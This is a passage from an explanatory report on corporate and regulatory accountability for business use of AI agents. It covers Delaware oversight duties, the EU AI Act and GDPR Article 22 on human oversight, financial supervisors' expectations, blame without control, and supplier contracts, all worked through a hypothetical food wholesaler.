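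*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) got past that barrier. The case arose after three people died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. Delaware's Supreme Court revived a shareholder's claim against the directors because it alleged that the board had made no effort to keep itself informed about food safety, a "mission critical" subject for an ice cream maker. A legal memo, *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019), adds that leaving compliance entirely to managers may itself be a failure of oversight. But the court did not decide whether the directors were liable, and Gibson Dunn (2019) considered the facts too extreme for the case to apply to most mature companies.

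In January 2023, a Delaware court confirmed that officers, the senior executives who run a company, have a duty of oversight, as directors do. McDonald's shareholders alleged that its head of human resources had consciously ignored red flags about sexual harassment, and the court let the claim proceed (Millard, Frank and colleagues, *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*). Young Conaway's *Distressed Governance Tracker* (2023) explains that directors answer for the whole business, while an officer's duty may cover only their own area. In March the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors (Goodwin, 2023). The directors had known about the problem but had responded with measures such as new training and policies.

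None of these cases involved AI, but the wholesaler sells food, so the comparison with Blue Bell is fairly direct. If the agent overspent heavily on napkins, the directors would probably not be liable, because Delaware courts rarely treat business losses as oversight failures. In 2009, one court dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages. Peanuts, however, are a food safety risk, and a board that had never asked whether an AI agent chooses substitute ingredients would look much like Blue Bell's.

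To meet the duty, the wholesaler's board should receive regular reports on AI systems that could break the law or injure someone, and managers should have to report serious incidents at once. The minutes should record how the board responded. If the board learns of two allergen errors and orders an approval step, a third error shouldn't make its members liable. An operations director who hears of the errors and deliberately does nothing is more likely to be held liable than directors who weren't told, provided those directors had set up a real reporting system.

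### Laws that require human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems used for purposes it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Under Article 26, businesses that use these systems must monitor them, generally keep their logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

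High-risk status depends mainly on what a system is for, not on how autonomously it acts. Screening job applicants and scoring people's creditworthiness are high-risk uses, but issuing refunds to restaurants is not. These articles may therefore not apply to an agent that pays out $5,000 a day in refunds, even though they generally cover one that only ranks applicants for a recruiter. A business that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can also take on the developer's duties under Article 25.

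An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company buying recruitment software now will probably still be using it when the duties take effect, so it should ask the supplier how it will comply.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

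The hard part is telling when a decision is solely automated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. Under SCHUFA's reading, SCHUFA and the lender could each say the other was responsible, and the applicant would lose the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR.

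Suppose the wholesaler buys payment scores on café owners who trade under their own names, and a clerk refuses credit to everyone who scores below 40. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score probably counts as the decision, even though the clerk enters the refusal. If she studies each owner's payment history and often departs from the score, it probably doesn't. This is similar to the test of control in the napkin example.

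The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions if the business provides safeguards. The Act still treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", so having a clerk approve everything unread may not count.

Some laws require businesses to give customers access to a person, rather than have a person review the AI's decisions. From 1 January 2027, a California business must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call the customer back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

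### What financial supervisors expect

The main American guidance on banks' use of models excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and it isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the guidance on 17 April. The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued it with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to replace guidance from 2011. The three agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

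As a result, the guidance covers a statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will repay, but not an agent that reads the estimate and moves the money. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks still have to manage the agent's risks under their supervisors' general expectations. Banks have to work out for themselves what that means.

By June, questions about AI had become a routine part of bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that American regulators were asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a list of questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank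 examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank could therefore face hard questions about an AI agent it built without a federal standard to follow. Brokers with direct access to markets are in a clearer position, since the Market Access Rule requires them to enforce limits whether or not they use AI.

British supervisors rely more on personal accountability. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan new rules for AI. But under the existing Senior Managers Regime, if a firm breaks the rules, it can act against the senior manager responsible for that area if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The Bank of England has been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of AI, according to Anand and colleagues.

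In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk for financial institutions that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Under the proposals, boards and senior managers would be responsible for overseeing AI risk, and firms would list their AI uses and assess each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The proposals are separate from IMDA's voluntary framework.

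### Blame without control

Rules that name a responsible person can place the blame for an automated system's failure on someone who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice for such an emergency.

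A refund clerk could end up in the same position. If she has no real chance to check a claim, her approval mostly gives the company someone to blame. The courts are unlikely to make her pay, since customers sue companies, as Moffatt did, but the company could still dismiss her and say it has solved the problem.

The objection is right about the clerk, but the company should still name people and match blame to control. The head of customer service can fairly answer for the refund agent because she can suspend it, but the finance director should answer for refusing her the staff to check it. Article 26 of the AI Act supports this approach by requiring that the people overseeing a system have authority and support as well as training. Britain's "reasonable steps" test also gives managers some protection, so an owner who has asked for more reviewers should keep a copy of the request.

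### What a supplier contract can shift

The wholesaler can ask the agent's supplier to share the cost of mistakes, for example through an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the wholesaler for certain losses. But Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, stresses that such terms don't bind consumers or regulators. The injured diner can still sue the wholesaler, which then has to recover the money from the supplier. Courts may also look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

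Supplier contracts often limit how much the wholesaler can recover. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026), a business writer's blog post, cites an insurance industry report for the claim that standard contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. If the wholesaler pays $2,000 a month, the cap is $24,000. That would cover nearly five days of refunds at the $5,000 daily limit but leave $976,000 of a $1 million allergy claim unpaid.

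The wholesaler's insurance may not cover an injury caused by an AI agent's substitution. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, cites a report that standard policies leave significant gaps for claims involving generative AI. The wholesaler should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers such an injury. If it doesn't, the wholesaler should buy cover that does or leave allergen decisions to people.

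A small customer may find it easier to negotiate for information than for a higher cap. According to Goryachev, companies now ask for audit trails, kill switches and advance notice of model changes. Notice is especially valuable to the wholesaler because, under its charter, an approval ends when the model changes, and the committee can't apply that rule to a change it doesn't know about.
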